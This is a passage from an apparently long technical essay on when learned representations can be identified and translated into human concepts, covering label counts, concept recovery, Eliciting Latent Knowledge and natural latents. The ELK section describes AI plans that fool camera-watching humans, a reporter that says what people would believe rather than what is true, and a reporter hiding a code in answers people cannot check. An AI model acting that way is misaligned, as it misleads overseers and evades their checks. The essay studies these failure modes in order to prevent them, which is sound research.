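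Each place cell in a rat's brain, for example, is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations have strong excitatory connections. Several models of route planning use these connections to find the shortest path to a goal. By contrast, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models' activations for colour words modestly mirror the similarities among the colours. Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of the activations mirroring something else, such as the way people use colour words, which in turn mirrors the colours.

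Requiring a state to play a causal role excludes arbitrary relations, but it doesn't determine what the state represents. The chaser uses its memory to follow the target, yet five matchings between memory states and cells still fit the dynamics. Causation also leaves open which link in a causal chain a state represents, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. For example, a dog affects a person's brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and the resulting brain activity might represent the dog, the light or the image.

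Many philosophers think the content of a state depends on what the system is set up to do with it. In a network that moves an arm, this favours saying that a state represents the elbow angle rather than the pixels. It helps less with a network trained only to predict camera images.

### How many labels are enough

A labelled example pairs an activation vector with a human description of the same situation. It provides the kind of direct connection that Newman said structure alone does not provide. The number of examples we need depends on what the theory does not determine.

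| Remaining ambiguity for a d-dimensional state | Labelled states that settle it |
|---|---|
| Signed permutations | One, if its values are nonzero and all differ in size |
| Rotations and reflections | d linearly independent states (d − 1 leave only one possible reflection) |
| Invertible linear maps | d linearly independent states |
| Invertible linear maps plus an unknown offset | d + 1 states that do not lie in a common hyperplane |
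| Smooth invertible maps | No finite number |

Suppose a linear map A takes each state to its representation. We put d independent labelled states into the columns of a matrix Z and their representations into the columns of Y. Then Y = AZ, so A = YZ⁻¹. With fewer than d independent states, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the labels don't determine how A acts on that direction.

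Errors in the labels raise the number of labels needed, but not by much. If the errors are independent with variance σ², a least-squares fit to n labels has an average squared error of dσ²/n on the labelled states, where d is the number of latent variables. With ten latent variables and label errors of about 0.1 radian, 1,000 labels reduce the fit's typical error to 0.01 radian.

A smooth invertible map, by contrast, can fit every label and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose we have labelled arm poses at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 radians from the average pose. One such map leaves poses closer than 1.1 or further than 1.4 where they are, and rotates those in between about the average. The angle of rotation rises smoothly from zero to half a turn at a distance of 1.25, then falls smoothly back to zero. This map fits all the labels but sends the pose (1.25, 0) to (−1.25, 0). Any finite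 set of labels leaves a gap between distances where a similar map can be built. If the poses are Gaussian, the map also preserves their distribution, as the spiral does, so unlabelled data would not reveal the error.

If we can limit how fast the readout varies, each label also constrains nearby poses. But covering the whole space with labels becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. A grid with ten values per joint has 100 points for two joints and ten million for seven. This is why a proof of linear identifiability is valuable to someone who wants a readable model, even though it doesn't supply names for the model's variables.

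Labels can also help to choose among trained models. In 2020, Francesco Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models to test how well a little supervision would solve the selection problem they had found the year before. Labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset were enough to pick out well-disentangled models, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. Using labels during training also helped. However, selection works only if some runs have already learned a good representation, and the datasets were simple images with known factors.

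### Recovering only the concepts one wants

A user who cares about only a few latent variables doesn't need to label them all. In 2024, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues proved an identifiability result for chosen concepts. They define a concept as a linear function of the latent variables and give the learner datasets that favour particular values of that concept.

The direction of the forearm is z₁ + z₂. Suppose two collections of images weight the poses by Gaussian curves in this sum, both with variance 1, the first centred at 0 and the second at 1. As in Khemakhem and colleagues' proof, the mixing function cancels when we divide an image's probability density in the second collection by its density in the first. The logarithm of this ratio is z₁ + z₂ plus a constant, so the learner can recover the forearm's direction without separating the shoulder from the elbow.

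Under the theorem, several concepts can be recovered at once from sufficiently varied datasets, up to their order, scale and shift. The number of datasets needed depends on the number of concepts, whereas many results in causal representation learning require interventions on every latent variable. People specify the concepts through their choice of datasets, since someone has to collect images that favour each one. Each concept must also be linear in the latent variables, which "the arm is about to knock over a glass" probably isn't.

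### What the network represents or what a person would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a problem that arises from the labels. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake would also look good, but the predictor must take the replacement into account to forecast the video correctly. Engineers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's activations.

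The engineers hope for a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person who watched the predicted video would say. People supply training answers only for situations they are sure they understand, and both reporters answer all these questions correctly. They disagree when the video would fool a person, which is when the engineers most need a correct answer. If the labelers make mistakes, the simulator fits the training answers better than the translator does.

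Christiano and colleagues call the central difficulty ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model represents. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, for example, while a person thinks of a diamond and a robber. The task is to find the correspondence between the predictor's ontology and the person's.

This is a failure of uniqueness, and a two-variable example shows why the label count above doesn't prevent it. Let t be 1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't. Let v be 1 if the video shows a diamond and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose both variables are linearly readable from the predictor's activations. In every situation that people label reliably, t = v, so every readout of the form

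αt + (1 − α)v

fits the labels perfectly. With α = 1 it is the translator, and with α = 0 it is the simulator. Two independent labelled states would determine α, but all the labelled states lie on the line t = v. A state off that line is one in which the video misleads the people who provide the labels. A million more labels of the same kind would not help, just as more data from the policy a = kz would not reveal the effect of actions.

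### Attempts to separate the two readouts

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a situation in which training would still produce the simulator. Some proposals try to get correct labels for cases where t and v differ. For example, a person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and then label the result. Training on these labels rules out a simulator of an ordinary viewer, but not a reporter that makes the best inference that human understanding allows. Such a reporter would fail only when tampering relies on facts no human knows.

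AI assistants could help people understand more, but training a predictor might discover some facts far more efficiently than any process of explaining them. People could instead adopt the model that predicts best, but if it had no variable for diamonds, they would not know how to use it to answer questions about diamonds.

Other proposals keep the same labels and add a preference for one kind of reporter. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. The last three rows of the table come from the contest.

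| Preference added to training | Situation in which the simulator can still win |
|---|---|
| Simple reporters | The predictor's model is so large that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Fast reporters | Working out what a person would conclude is easy in all the training cases |
| Reporters that use early steps of the predictor's computation | The predictor settles that nobody will notice a theft before it settles whether the theft happens |
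| Reporters that work with few predictors | The simulator checks that it has the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers otherwise |
| Reporters with consistent answers across situations | The simulator adjusts its answers to pass every check a person can apply |
| Reporters whose answers help another AI system | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Reporters whose answers change gradually with the predictor's state | The predictor stores sentences, so a small change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning |
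| Reporters that agree with one another | All of them are simulators |

The third row depends on a robber who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber might still not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe can therefore answer "yes" too early. The last row repeats the gap between statistical and structural identifiability.

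These counterexamples are constructed and do not show that ordinary training usually finds a simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible failure. They consider some ideas unfinished rather than refuted. For instance, they can't rule out that some set of training questions would be demanding enough to make translation the fastest way to answer them.

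Experiments give some reason for optimism. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt mentioned a character called Bob. Linear probes trained on prompts without Bob usually recovered the right answer when Bob was present, though they did less well on questions harder than those they were trained on. A readout can therefore generalise to what a model represents rather than what it outputs. But the researchers could check which readout they had found because they knew the right answers. Engineers could not check this way if their predictor had a better model of the vault than they did.

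### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if any two agents that predicted the same observations had to share some of their variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this happens. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

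- Mediation. Once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy. X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example. If two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium each contain a vast number of molecules, measuring either portion gives the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no further information about the other.

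The theorem applies to any latent variable Λ′ that Bob might use, as long as Λ′ also satisfies mediation. If Alice's Λ is natural, it is a function of Λ′, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given Λ′. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so only one value of Λ is possible once we know Λ′.

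No weaker condition on Alice's variable would guarantee this for every Bob. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors, measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of observed quantities grows, so Wentworth and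 Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large ones.

### How much natural latents translate

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the robot arm through the same two cameras, and each camera's image determines the arm's pose. If the images have nothing else in common, the pose is a natural latent. If the room's lighting also affects both images, they share more than the pose, and the natural latent (if there is one) must include the lighting.

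The elbow angle alone is not natural in either case, because the shoulder also affects both images. It could be natural for two sensors that each respond only to the elbow. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on which observations we compare. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide the observations.

The theorem also guarantees little about the form of the translation. Some function converts Bob's variable into Alice's, but it can be the spiral or something far less regular. The label count above shows how hard such a function can be to find when its form is unrestricted. When Bob's variable is the whole of X₁, converting it into the pose is as hard as reading the pose from a raw image. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

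Natural latents may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either observation and explains all the dependence between them. The Gaussian world in which LeJEPA provably succeeds has no exact natural latent between its two views. No function of one view has a correlation of more than ρ with any function of the other, and ρ is below 1, so only a constant can be computed exactly from each view alone, and a constant can't explain their dependence. A representation can therefore be identifiable up to a rotation even in a world with no exact natural latent.

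Wentworth and Lorell note that most interesting cases are approximate. They argue that systems with limited capacity should tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that still explains what the observations share. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they cite babies learning words from a handful of examples and researchers merging neural networks. These facts fit the theory, but they don't show that the shared concepts meet its two conditions, or that a particular concept such as "the camera is showing a fake" meets them.

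### Identifiability for a purpose

If no single group of transformations is right for every purpose, one response is to choose the group to suit the purpose. Kori and Russo argue that identifiability should be stated for a particular component of a world model and a particular use. The target is the weakest equivalence that still preserves the predictions, interventions or decisions that matter for that use.

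The components must also change together. Let T be the transformation that converts one model's states into the other's. The transition rules have to match after applying T, and so do the effects of actions. The utility function, which scores actions and states, must satisfy

Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s).

If these conditions hold and the encoder and decoder lose no relevant information, corresponding policies have the same expected utility in both models. In the example with two coloured blocks, the utility function must change along with the slots and the action labels. Otherwise, a robot told to bring the red block to the goal would bring the blue one.

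The same approach shows how much an engineer needs to know about the two-joint arm for different purposes.

| Purpose | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|
| Predict the next image | Any smooth invertible relabelling, if the transition rule and decoder change with it |
| Move towards a pose shown in a picture | A rotation or reflection |
| Raise an alarm when the elbow passes 90 degrees | How the shoulder is represented, and an increasing function of the elbow angle if one label marks 90 degrees |
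| Report the elbow angle in degrees | How the shoulder is represented |

The second row restates the planning theorem for LeJEPA. The third row explains why the safety monitor failed when its designers could calibrate it only below 60 degrees. Even if the representation had a separate coordinate for the elbow, the designers would need a label at the threshold unless the theory guaranteed that this coordinate was linear in the angle.

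Causal claims require more than predictions do. A graph in which the shoulder influences the elbow can imply the same correlations as one in which the elbow influences the shoulder. Someone who only watches the arm can't tell two such graphs apart, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how moving one joint will affect the other.

Kori and Russo offer a framework but no algorithm or experiments, and their definition requires someone to state the purpose in advance. That is easy for an alarm on one joint but much harder for an overseer who wants to ask a model about dangers nobody has listed. The purpose is at least clear in the vault example. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers about whether the diamond is there, so no acceptable equivalence can treat them as the same, but the training answers do not distinguish between them.
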